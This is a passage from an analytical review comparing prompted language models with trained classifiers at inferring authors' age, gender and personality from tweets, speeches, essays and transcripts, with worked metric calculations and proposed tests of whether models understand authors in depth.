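In the test group, 64.4% of the users were men. Given that share, accuracy and macro F1 together determine how many men and women each model classified correctly. With equal amounts of text, GPT-3.5 must have recognised about 74% of the men and 80% of the women, and the encoder about 93% of the men and 80% of the women. A different cutoff could have made GPT-3.5 misclassify fewer men, but it would then have missed more women. The encoder avoided most of the errors on men without missing more women, so it distinguished the two groups better.

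The age results are harder to interpret because GPT-3.5's accuracy was 32.0%, well below the majority-class baseline, while its F1 was about twice the baseline's. Flan-T5 had a similar F1 but much higher accuracy. GPT-3.5 probably placed many of the over-40s, the largest group, in younger groups. The encoder learned from fine-tuning that almost half of these users were over 40, whereas GPT-3.5 had only two examples from each age group. Asking for an age in years and correlating the answers with actual ages would show how much of the gap between the encoder and GPT-3.5 came from this difference.

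#### What the profile and the name added

Most of the information GPT-3.5 could use was in the tweets. With the profile text alone, its F1 was .649 for gender and .211 for age, even with examples in the prompt. Adding the tweets to the profile raised the encoder's F1 for age from .333 to .602.

For gender, Lupo and colleagues report an F1 of .816 and an accuracy of 72.5% for the encoder with the profile alone. These can't both be right, because macro F1 can't exceed accuracy when there are two classes. The formula above is largest when a equals b, and it then equals the accuracy. The columns are probably swapped, which would make the F1 .725. A larger version of the encoder has the same problem, with an F1 of .930 and an accuracy of 90.9%.

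When the researchers included names, the gender classifier was almost perfect, as expected, because the gender labels came from names. Adding names, usernames, account dates and follower counts to the larger encoder's input raised its F1 for age only from .611 to .635.

#### The same models in German

Lupo and colleagues also tested the models on 388 German users, without further training. The encoder's F1 for gender fell to .743, while Flan-T5 scored .808 and GPT-3.5 only .482. The prompted Flan-T5 was ahead in German, which the encoder had not been fine-tuned on, but a lead of this size is uncertain with so few users. Part of what the encoder learned about gender during fine-tuning seems to have been specific to Italian. On age, the encoder was still clearly better, at .458 compared with .290 for Flan-T5 and .314 for GPT-3.5.

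### Speeches in the US Congress

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied how rewriting a text with a language model affects its clues about the author. They needed classifiers that worked on the original texts, so they compared trained classifiers with zero-shot prompting.

The age and gender tests used speeches by 710 members of Congress, with up to about 4,000 words from each. The sample was balanced by gender and across four age groups: 27 to 40, 41 to 55, 56 to 70, and over 70. The trained classifiers used weighted word counts, vectors from an OpenAI embedding model, or Longformer, an encoder for long documents. The prompted model was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest version of a model Meta released in 2024. The scores are macro F1.

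| Target | Trained classifiers, average | Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | .351 | .121 | .244 |
| Gender | .694 | .494 | .495 |

Llama scored .121 for age, half of the roughly .25 that guessing evenly among the four age groups would give. A model that gives every speaker the same age group scores .40 on that group and 0 on the other three, for an average of .10. Guessing at random between only two of the groups gives an average of .17. Llama's score lies between these two averages, so it must have given most speakers the same one or two labels, unless many of its answers were invalid.

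A model that identified the texts as congressional speeches might predict that the speaker was middle-aged, which is a good guess for Congress but a poor one for a sample with equal age groups. We therefore can't tell from the score whether Llama could distinguish older speakers from younger ones. A better test would be to give it two speeches at a time and ask which speaker was older.

The result for gender is more informative. Llama's macro F1 of .494 may slightly understate how well it could distinguish the genders, because leaning toward one answer lowers macro F1. But on equal groups, a model with that score can be right at most about 58% of the time. The trained classifiers, which were trained on fewer than 600 speakers, must have been right at least 69% of the time on average, because accuracy on equal groups is never lower than macro F1.

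The trained average somewhat overstates how well trained classifiers perform, because Sourati and colleagues included only those that beat chance on the original texts. It also combines classifiers that use word counts with classifiers that use other inputs, so it does not show how far word counts alone outperformed Llama. Llama's results are weak evidence about what prompting can achieve, because the model dates from 2024 and has only 8 billion weights.

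### Disclosure and style

Text can reveal an author's age or gender through disclosures, such as "my 40th birthday" or "my husband and I", or through style. Disclosures may be rare, but one is often enough to infer the author's age or gender. Style consists of small differences in how often people use ordinary words, so inferring either from style takes more than a single sentence.

Prompted models should be good at using statements that reveal the writer's age or gender. A word-count model can give "husband" a large weight, but it can't distinguish "my husband" from "her husband" unless it also counts phrases. An unusual disclosure may have no weight, since methods like Park and colleagues' drop rare words and phrases. "My dad's 40th birthday" raises a word-count model's estimate of the writer's age, while a model that interprets the whole phrase will infer that the writer is probably young.

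Trained word-based models have an advantage in detecting differences of style. In the congressional speeches, women used more social words than men, with a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. If usage is roughly normally distributed in both groups, a randomly chosen woman uses more of these words than a randomly chosen man only about 60% of the time. A reader would hardly notice such a difference, but a trained model can measure it over thousands of words and combine it with hundreds of others. People would probably do poorly at this too, even though they have a rich understanding of other people, so a prompted model's failure to use such differences is weak evidence that it lacks a rich model of the author.

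Whether a prompted or a trained model predicts gender more accurately can depend on how many authors of the test texts disclose their gender. In an invented example, a prompted model is right for 98% of authors who disclose it and 60% of those who don't, while a trained model is right for 80% of both groups. If 30% of authors disclose their gender, the prompted model is right 71% of the time, which is worse than the trained model. If 70% do, it is right 87% of the time, which is better.

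Llama's results on the congressional speeches fit this account. On the same 710 speakers, it scored .602 for party, compared with .490 for chance and .664 for the trained classifiers. Politicians express their positions in their speeches, but a speech about a tariff seldom mentions the speaker's gender. Llama could evidently infer something about the speakers from these texts, so its poor result on gender was not a general failure to follow the task.

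GPT-3.5 was wrong about the gender of almost a quarter of the Italian users, even though Italian grammar often reveals it. A tired man writes "stanco" and a tired woman "stanca", and masking removed stated ages but not these endings. Either the users' recent tweets contained few such endings or GPT-3.5 failed to use some of them. Reporting accuracy separately for users with and without these clues would show which.

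#### Changing the style and keeping the content

Sourati and colleagues' main experiment comes close to separating style from content. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite texts with instructions such as "Rephrase the following text", then applied the classifiers trained on the originals to the rewrites. The meaning changed little, judging by the similarity of the texts' vectors, so a classifier that relied only on what the speaker had said should have scored about the same.

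| Target | Original speeches | Rewritten speeches | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | .351 | .260 | .244 |
| Gender | .694 | .623 | .495 |
| Party | .664 | .591 | .490 |

Rewriting the speeches removed about 85% of the classifiers' advantage over chance for age and 36% for gender. Women's greater use of negative emotion words was also no longer statistically significant in the rewritten speeches, although their greater use of social words remained significant. Trained classifiers therefore seem to rely considerably on wording, particularly for age.

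The percentages probably overstate the role of style. Party should depend more on content, but its score fell by about as much as gender's, so part of the loss must come from applying the classifiers to a kind of text they weren't trained on. Rewriting also made the classifiers label far more speakers as old, which can lower macro F1 by itself. Testing a prompted model on both the original and rewritten speeches would help show whether it relies mainly on content. If it does, its scores should hardly change.

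#### When a stylistic clue misleads

Prompted models also use style, but they may be relying on a stereotype. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of six frontier language models that misjudged authors' ages. It used texts by authors of known age that go against the usual association between formal writing and older authors. This association often holds in ordinary text, so a trained model would learn it too and would probably make the same mistakes. The test can show that a model relies on formality, but not that prompted models rely on it more than trained ones do.

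### Newer models

Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on podcast transcripts. The models compared about 200 words by one speaker with 20 utterances by another, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the two were to share the same sex or age group. The researchers report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cutoff where a model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects pairs equally often. Guessing gives an equal error rate of .50.

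When the two samples came from different episodes, GPT-5-mini's error rate for sex was .377 and Llama's was .420. Being right about 62% of pairs sounds poor, but the model has to judge two people. If it identifies each speaker's sex correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it is right about the pair with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

because two errors cancel out. A pair accuracy of 62% then corresponds to about 75% for each speaker. This is close to GPT-3.5's accuracy on the Italian users, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

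The same study includes word counts and several encoders, but Tsaprazlis and colleagues did not train these methods to predict sex or age. They used them only to measure how similar the two transcripts were overall, and two women who talk about different subjects may have very dissimilar transcripts. SentenceBERT, one of the encoders, had error rates of .468 to .508 for sex, close to guessing. The prompted models' lead over SentenceBERT therefore doesn't show that they would beat a classifier trained on labelled speakers.

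The prompted models stayed near chance on age, but some of this poor result may come from wrong labels. The sex and age labels were estimates that other models made from recordings of the speakers' voices. In a check of 50 recordings per attribute, these estimates matched the majority of three human listeners 98% of the time for sex but only 64% for age group.

According to Tsaprazlis and colleagues, Staab and colleagues found that language models could infer personal attributes from 520 Reddit profiles that people had labelled by hand. If the annotators worked from the profiles alone, they could label only what a reader can discover there. Such labels would favour a model that looks for what users reveal about themselves over one that counts stylistic differences.

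The podcast collection has more than 12,500 speakers, enough to train a word-count classifier for sex on most of them and test it against newer prompted models on the rest. Measuring accuracy separately for speakers who disclose their sex and speakers who don't would show how much each method relies on those disclosures.

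## Whether equal accuracy means the same kind of model

Equal accuracy is evidence against added depth in prompted models only if a deeper picture of authors should lead to more accurate predictions of their traits. Depth may add too little accuracy for a small test to detect, however, and two predictors with the same accuracy may be right about different people.

### How much accuracy depth should add

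Imagine a word counter and a reader who know the same links between words and extraversion. The reader also notices when the context reverses a word's usual meaning, as in "I left the party after ten minutes", and the counter doesn't. If this happens at random to a share e of the relevant words, then

counter's r = (1 − 2e) × reader's r,

because each reversed word takes away a point that the reader gets right and adds one in the wrong direction. Suppose that e is 5% and the counter's correlation is .38, the average for Park and colleagues' model. The reader's correlation would then be only .42. A researcher who tested both on the same people would need about 1,000 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The GPT-3 study had 142 people, and the trained models in the Kent State comparisons had about 104 test interviewees.

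A prompted model may also have to estimate each cue's weight without the labels that a trained model learns from. If it gained .04 by taking context into account but lost .04 through badly chosen weights, it would be as accurate as the word-based model, but for different reasons.

### Right about the same people or different ones

Suppose two predictors each classify 60 people out of 100 correctly. If they are correct on the same 60, the second adds nothing to the first. If their errors are independent, both are correct on 36 people, exactly one is correct on 48, and both are wrong on 16. They agree on 52 people, and their shared answer is correct for 69% of them.

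For continuous scores, the equivalent calculation uses three correlations. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two predictors' correlations with the questionnaire, and p the correlation between their predictions. The best weighted sum of the two has a correlation R with the questionnaire, where

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂p) / (1 − p²).

Subtracting r₁² gives the second predictor's incremental validity, the accuracy it adds to the first:

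R² − r₁² = (r₂ − p r₁)² / (1 − p²).

The second predictor adds nothing when r₂ equals p × r₁, because its correlation with the trait then comes entirely from its overlap with the first.

The example below uses .37 for a trained word-based model and .31 for a prompted one. Peters and Matz cite the first figure for Park and colleagues' model and report the second as their own average for GPT-4. The two figures come from different samples. Neither study reports p, so the values of p below are invented.

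| Correlation between the predictions (p) | Correlation of the best combination (R) |
|---|---|
| .1 | .46 |
| .4 | .41 |
| .8 | .37 |

At p = .4, GPT-4 would add information that the word counts lack, but only enough to rank one or two more pairs of people correctly in every hundred. At p = .8, it would add almost nothing. The separate accuracies are .37 and .31 in every row.

A researcher could measure p without any questionnaire scores, because it involves only the two sets of predictions. But a high p doesn't prove that the two predictors work alike, since they can reach the same ratings in different ways. A low p may only mean that one of them responds to irrelevant features of the text.

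Combining two predictors can improve accuracy just because averaging cancels some of their random errors. The fair control is to combine the word-based model with another shallow model. If adding the prompted model improves accuracy more than adding the second shallow model does, the prompted model probably uses information that shallow models don't.

### Estimates of the overlap

Some published results allow a rough estimate of p. If a researcher puts two sets of predictions on the same scale and averages them with equal weights, the average has a correlation of

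r_avg = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2p),

which can be solved for p. Lynn and colleagues' neural network and Park and colleagues' ridge regression had corrected correlations of .55 and .56, and their average had .58. This implies that p was about .8, so the two trained models mostly made the same predictions. Park and colleagues' word-based model and the ratings by Facebook friends had correlations of .39 and .32, and .45 when averaged, which implies a p of only about .2 to .3. Friends know things about a person that the posts leave out, so a low overlap is what one would expect.

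The job interviews allow a similar estimate of how strongly a trained and a prompted model's scores correlate. Sylvara and colleagues measured each trait with self-reports, human raters, the trained model and Llama 3.1. They report that scores for the same trait from different methods correlated at .404 on average among the students and .427 among the working adults. The four methods make six pairs, and the correlations for five of them are known. If the averages are simple means, the trained model and Llama must have correlated at about .62 among the students and .75 among the working adults.

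Adding the trained model to Llama would raise the correlation with the human raters only from .68 to .70 among the students and from .73 to .75 among the working adults, according to the combination formula. It would barely raise the students' correlation with self-reports.

The two models also agreed with each other more than their agreement with the raters can explain. If each model's scores had been the raters' judgement plus independent errors, the two sets of scores would have correlated at about .44 among the students, even after allowing for noise in the raters' scores. The models must have shared some errors, perhaps because both scored long or polished answers higher. In these interviews, a small encoder with a regression on top and a much larger prompted model seem to have scored people in much the same way. But the trained model had learned from human ratings, and Llama had been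 given the raters' written rules, so both were imitating the same raters.

#### Adding GPT-3.5's answers to trained models

Amin, Cambria and Schuller (2023), in *Can ChatGPT's Responses Boost Traditional Natural Language Processing?*, tested the combination directly. They used 5,992 First Impressions transcripts for training and 1,997 for testing, and asked the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to guess whether each speaker was high or low on a trait and briefly explain why. They converted the transcripts and answers into word counts or RoBERTa vectors, then trained a neural network on the transcript, the answer or both. They did the same for tweets labelled as positive or negative in sentiment.

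The table shows percentages. Those in the last row are calculated from the class sizes.

| Input to the trained network | Personality, accuracy | Personality, average recall | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts of the text | 61.7 | 52.8 | 73.9 |
| Word counts of the text and GPT-3.5's answer | 61.8 | 53.6 | 80.9 |
| RoBERTa vectors of the text | 64.1 | 56.8 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa vectors of the text and GPT-3.5's answer | 63.7 | 55.9 | 81.2 |
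| RoBERTa vectors of GPT-3.5's answer alone | 61.0 | 51.1 | 80.3 |
| None (majority class) | 60.4 | 50.0 | 50.5 |

GPT-3.5's answers improved both trained models on sentiment, so the method can detect useful additional information when there is some. On personality, the answers made no difference beyond chance, and averaging the models' predictions didn't help either. Adding word counts to the RoBERTa model also didn't improve its accuracy on personality, so the lack of a gain isn't specific to GPT-3.5.

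Amin and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT has "novel knowledge" that can improve existing methods. Their results support this for sentiment but not for personality, where they attribute the lack of improvement to ChatGPT's poor performance. ChatGPT's personality answers alone barely beat the majority-class baseline, so they had little to add, regardless of how much they overlapped with the text. The personality labels were again strangers' impressions of a video.

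Language models can also supply extra material for training smaller models. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (2024), a review of personality research on language models, reports that Hu and colleagues had a language model analyze the meaning, sentiment and style of social media posts, then used the analyses to help train a smaller model. Zhu and colleagues list this as an improvement over training without the analyses. But the analyses may have helped mainly by giving the smaller model more to learn from, so the improvement doesn't show that the language model understood the people who wrote the posts.

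### Masking the content words

Changing the text and seeing how the predictions change gives more direct evidence of which cues a model uses. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) did this with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models had to classify each author as high or low on each Big Five trait from one text, with no labelled examples.

The texts were of three kinds:

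- single Facebook statuses by 164 users, averaging 17 words, chosen so that about half the users were high on each trait;
- introductions that 226 graduate students had posted in the forum of an online course, averaging 89 words;
- the 2,468 student essays, averaging 672 words.

Harbison and Goel then masked most of the content words. They kept punctuation, emoticons, function words such as "I", "not" and "the", and words for emotions and styles of thinking from two published word lists. They replaced everything else, including all numbers, with underscores, so "I'm not saying that I'm perfect" became "I'm not _ that I'm perfect". About 70% of the words in the essays and about 60% of those in the other texts remained.

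The first two columns of results give GPT-5.4-mini's correlations with the questionnaire labels on all the essays. The last two show how many of the ten combinations of five models and two prompts had a statistically significant correlation on a subset of 226 essays.

| Trait | GPT-5.4-mini, full text | GPT-5.4-mini, masked | Significant, full text | Significant, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .168 | .158 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
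| Conscientiousness | .220 | .121 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Extraversion | .187 | .147 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Agreeableness | .151 | .150 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Neuroticism | .115 | .083 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

These correlations are between pairs of high-or-low labels, so they are lower than correlations between continuous scores would be. The kappas on the full essays average .14. Because the classes are almost equal in size, this means GPT-5.4-mini was right about 57% of the time, the same as the average for Mairesse and colleagues' 2007 word-based system. GPT-5.4-mini dates from March 2026, but it is a small model in its family.

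Masking nearly halved the correlation for conscientiousness but didn't change the correlation for agreeableness. Harbison and Goel suggest that predicting conscientiousness depends more on what people write about. Masking would remove a student's remarks about deadlines and unfinished work but keep words of affection or anger, which may suggest how agreeable someone is.

The prompt may have made the effect of masking look smaller. For the full set of essays, Harbison and Goel used a prompt that told GPT-5.4-mini to judge only by writing style, word choice and language patterns. If the model followed this instruction, it was already ignoring some of the content that the mask removed. In the subset of 226 essays, masking lowered its correlation for conscientiousness from .149 to .078 with a basic prompt and from .115 to .087 with the style prompt, but with so few essays, the difference between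 these two drops could be due to chance.

In the students' introductions, extraversion was the only trait that most combinations of model and prompt could detect. Seven of the ten combinations produced a significant correlation when given the full text, and two did when given the masked text. The course's template asked for hobbies, and students who wrote about friends and sports gave the models obvious cues.

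For the Facebook statuses, only 4 of 50 correlations were significant, compared with 2 or 3 expected by chance, and none of those the researchers retested remained significant after masking. Peters and Matz got much better results using 200 statuses per person. All five models did similarly badly on single statuses, and Harbison and Goel take this as a sign that the problem may lie more in the text than in any one model.

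#### Why surviving the mask doesn't prove word counting

The masked text is still a sequence of words, so GPT-5.4-mini may judge agreeableness from more than counts of emotional words and pronouns. A language model can distinguish "I'm not happy" from "I'm happy", which both survive masking, without any other information about the author. It can also detect a shift from affection to anger, or that someone keeps qualifying what they say.

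A model may also have used different cues for the full and masked texts even if its correlation didn't change. It might judge agreeableness from stories about friends in the full text and from emotional words when the stories are gone. Its answers could then change for many people while its accuracy stayed the same. Harbison and Goel don't report how well each model's answers for the two versions agreed, which would help to show whether this happened. They warn that when a prediction survives masking, this shows only that the remaining words carry enough information to recover it.

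A fall in accuracy is no better evidence of depth. The mask removes "party", "homework" and thousands of other words that a trained word-based model would use, so that model's accuracy would also fall. Running it on the same masked and unmasked essays would show how large a fall to expect from word counting alone. Shuffling the masked words would show whether their order matters.

The models' explanations don't establish what information they used either. Harbison and Goel classified GPT-4o mini's explanations of its extraversion ratings for the students' introductions. When they asked it to focus on language, the share of explanations that mentioned topics or demographic facts fell from 50% to 32%, so the stated reasons depended partly on the instructions. With the basic prompt, sports and fitness came up 14 times in explanations of correct "high" ratings and 14 times in explanations of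 incorrect ones. A plausible explanation, such as that someone who enjoys team sports must be sociable, can therefore accompany a wrong rating as often as a right one.

### Removing the evidence a model points to

In *PsyTEx*, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had the language models select which passages to remove. They first asked each model how a trait shows in writing, then had it mark the passages in a text that met its own criteria. They deleted those passages and asked for a new rating. They expected accuracy to fall if the model had been using its knowledge of the trait. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and reran GPT-3.5 for comparison with earlier work.

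On the student essays, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 57% both before and after the deletions. The other models started between 52% and 55%, and their accuracy changed by at most 4 points, with some improving. Bhandarkar and colleagues conclude that the models lack "deep interpretive abilities" and may assign ratings without relying much on the relevant content.

The detailed results suggest a different explanation for GPT-4o. It evidently did respond to the passages, but they were almost as common in essays by students low on a trait as in those by students high on it. Before the passages were deleted, GPT-4o recognised 89% of the students who were high in openness but only 20% of those who were low. Afterwards, the figures were 46% and 75%. The share of students it called high in openness therefore fell from about 85% to about 36%. On conscientiousness, the share it called high fell from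 about 61% to 11%.

Here GPT-4o misjudged the evidence rather than ignoring it. Almost anyone who writes down their thoughts for 20 minutes will mention a plan or an unusual idea, so a good judge of people would give such remarks little weight. GPT-4o seems to have picked up signs of openness without accounting for how often people who aren't especially open show them too. A trained model learns that frequency from labelled authors.

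Bhandarkar and colleagues also describe errors that look like a lack of understanding. They had ChatGPT search for signs of narcissism, including a lack of empathy. It marked a passage in which the writer felt deeply for their grieving father, with the explanation that the writer showed empathy. It also marked another writer's wish to protect young people from eating disorders as a sign of grandiosity. In the first case, it correctly linked the passage to empathy but ignored whether the writer had or lacked it, much as a program counting the word "empathy" would. However, these are selected examples, and the study doesn't report how common such errors were.

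### Ratings may leave out what a model represents

A defender of prompted models could reply that these tests judge a model by its answers, which may reveal only part of what it has inferred about the author. For example, a model may distinguish between two authors internally but give both the same rating. Small changes in how researchers collect the answers can also affect the results. In pilot tests, Harbison and Goel found that forcing the output into a strict format weakened its correlations with the questionnaire labels, so they avoided it. In early trials for *From direct scoring to cue integration* (Yang and Li, 2026), ratings on a 1-to-5 scale tended to cluster at 3 and 4, so the researchers switched to a 1-to-9 scale.

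Yang and Li also compared asking a language model for a final rating with asking it for evidence. They showed 374 people, mostly young working adults in China, a picture with numbered characters. Participants explained aloud which character was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which characters they liked most and least. The researchers scored the transcripts in four ways, using LIWC categories, embeddings, direct ratings by a language model, and cues that a language model extracted for a trained model to combine. The extraction step distinguished remarks that described the speaker from those that described only someone the speaker admired.

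The extracted cues gave the best results, with an average correlation of .26 in absolute value and an average R² of .07. The direct ratings ranked people somewhat correctly, especially on extraversion, but their average R² was negative. They tended to be too high for people low in agreeableness or conscientiousness, and too low for people high in neuroticism or openness. Yang and Li caution that the cue method included training on questionnaire scores, which the direct ratings lacked, so its advantage can't be attributed to the cues alone.

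Embeddings have outperformed prompts in several comparisons, and fine-tuning greatly improved GPT-4.1 Mini's predictions from the Kent State interviews. But here too, the models may have learned the link between text and trait from the labels. A researcher could test this by training a regression on word counts with the same labels and crediting the language model only with its lead over that regression. A lead with only 20 or 30 labelled authors would be especially informative, because a regression learns little from so few examples.

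This defence maintains that the information is somewhere in the model, but concedes that the model can't draw on it when asked. A language model that represents an author's neuroticism but can't use that to answer a plain question about neuroticism has a less useful picture of the author than a person who can.

### A rating is not a next-word prediction

The case for superhuman modelling of authors rests on how language models learn to predict text, but a chat model's rating also depends on later training to follow instructions and give answers that people like. A model might use an author's anxiety to predict the next word and still be bad at rating that anxiety from 1 to 5.

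*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gives some indirect support for separating the two abilities. The study gave language models personality questionnaires and checked whether scores for the same trait agreed across questionnaires and scores for different traits stayed distinct. Models without instruction training failed both checks and instruction-trained versions did better, so the ability to give coherent answers about traits seems to come largely from that training. But the study measured the models' own simulated traits and didn't test how they judge the people who wrote a text.

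A researcher could avoid ratings altogether by using the probabilities that a model gives to an author's actual words. The model would process the same text twice, once after a statement that the writer is very outgoing and once after a statement that the writer is very reserved. The evidence for extraversion is then

Σ log [ p(word | earlier words, outgoing) / p(word | earlier words, reserved) ],

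with the sum running over all the words in the text. A word that is twice as likely from the outgoing writer adds 0.69, and a word that is half as likely subtracts 0.69. If next-word prediction has taught the model how extraverts write, the totals should be higher for extraverts.

*PsychAdapter* (2026) comes close to providing the tool for this. It adapts a language model to take trait scores as input and write accordingly. The model wrote about friends and social activities when extraversion was set high, and about solitary activities when it was set low. Running the model in reverse would mean finding the trait scores that make an author's real text most probable. But the adaptation adds a link between scores and text, so success would be weaker evidence about what ordinary language models learn by themselves.

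None of the comparisons above scored authors by next-word probabilities, so the objection does limit what they can show. But it isn't evidence of depth. A model could also predict an author's next words well by copying their favourite topics and expressions from earlier in the text. Its predictions would be evidence that it models the person only if they improved where copying can't help, such as when the author turns to a new subject.

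### Many attributes from one model

A score on a single task also doesn't measure how many tasks a prompted model can do. To predict a new attribute, a prompted model needs only a new question, whereas Park and colleagues' method needs a new set of labelled people and new weights. In Wright and colleagues' study, the kind of scores that agreed with personality questionnaires also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, a comparison of methods for measuring psychological qualities in text, reports that language models matched or exceeded established trained methods without extensive labelled data.

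Prompted models can predict many attributes without labels for them, which trained models can't do. A score for one trait doesn't measure this advantage. This breadth also makes it less likely that prompted models rely only on memorised word lists from personality research, since no such list exists for most attributes.

A language model's breadth may come from understanding individuals or from knowing how psychological qualities go together. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) shows how much the second kind of knowledge can achieve. The study gave language models the Big Five questionnaire answers of 816 people and had the models answer nine other psychological scales as those people would. The correlations between scales in the generated answers closely followed those in the human data, with an R² above .89. Predictions based on the scales' similarity in meaning were much less accurate.

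That figure describes the relations between scales across the whole group, not how accurately the models predicted any one person's answers. If the real correlations between three pairs of scales are .2, .3 and .4, and the generated ones are .5, .7 and .9, the pattern matches perfectly even though the simulated people are far too consistent. Zhu and colleagues report a similar result from a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 received people's trait scores and answered questionnaires on their behalf. Its answers matched the traits very closely but were more consistent than real people's. Both studies also gave the models questionnaire data, so neither tested whether the models could work out what an author is like from ordinary text.

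A model of an individual should handle unusual combinations of traits, such as a well-organised person who is often rude. General knowledge would suggest the wrong answer for this person, because conscientious people tend to be agreeable. A suitable test would be to predict which of two traits is higher in the same person, relative to each trait's average. A generally favourable impression of the person wouldn't help, since it raises both ratings.

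The job interviews suggest that this would be hard. Across the self-reports, human raters and both kinds of model, different methods' scores for the same trait correlated only slightly more strongly than scores for different traits. The difference was .20 among the students and .11 among the working adults. This reflects the short answers and the human measures as much as Llama, but it gives little evidence of a detailed picture of each person.

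### Superhuman models of authors

These defences are reasonable because researchers can test them. A model with a deeper understanding of authors could still outperform word counts when both use the same labels, predict the next word better on new subjects, or judge unusual people correctly. A model that did no better than a shallow one on any of these tests would be very hard to tell apart from one with no depth, though its supporters could still say that it understood authors in some way that never affected a prediction.

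Superhuman modelling is a stronger claim than depth because it requires a model to infer more about authors than a capable person could from the same text. The personality comparisons provide little evidence for it. GPT-3.5 did about as well as two untrained readers on the Czech letters, and Llama did about as well as the human raters on the job interviews when both were compared with the self-reports. None of the older or smaller models that Di Cursi and colleagues tested surpassed the strongest earlier systems, and there is no reason to think those systems were superhuman.

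The same results can't disprove the claim. Even a superhuman reader would score poorly on a 17-word status, and might do worse than a word-counting model trained on 66,000 people's questionnaire answers. Most of the language models tested were also released in 2023 or 2024, or were small versions of later ones, and researchers mostly asked them for a single rating.
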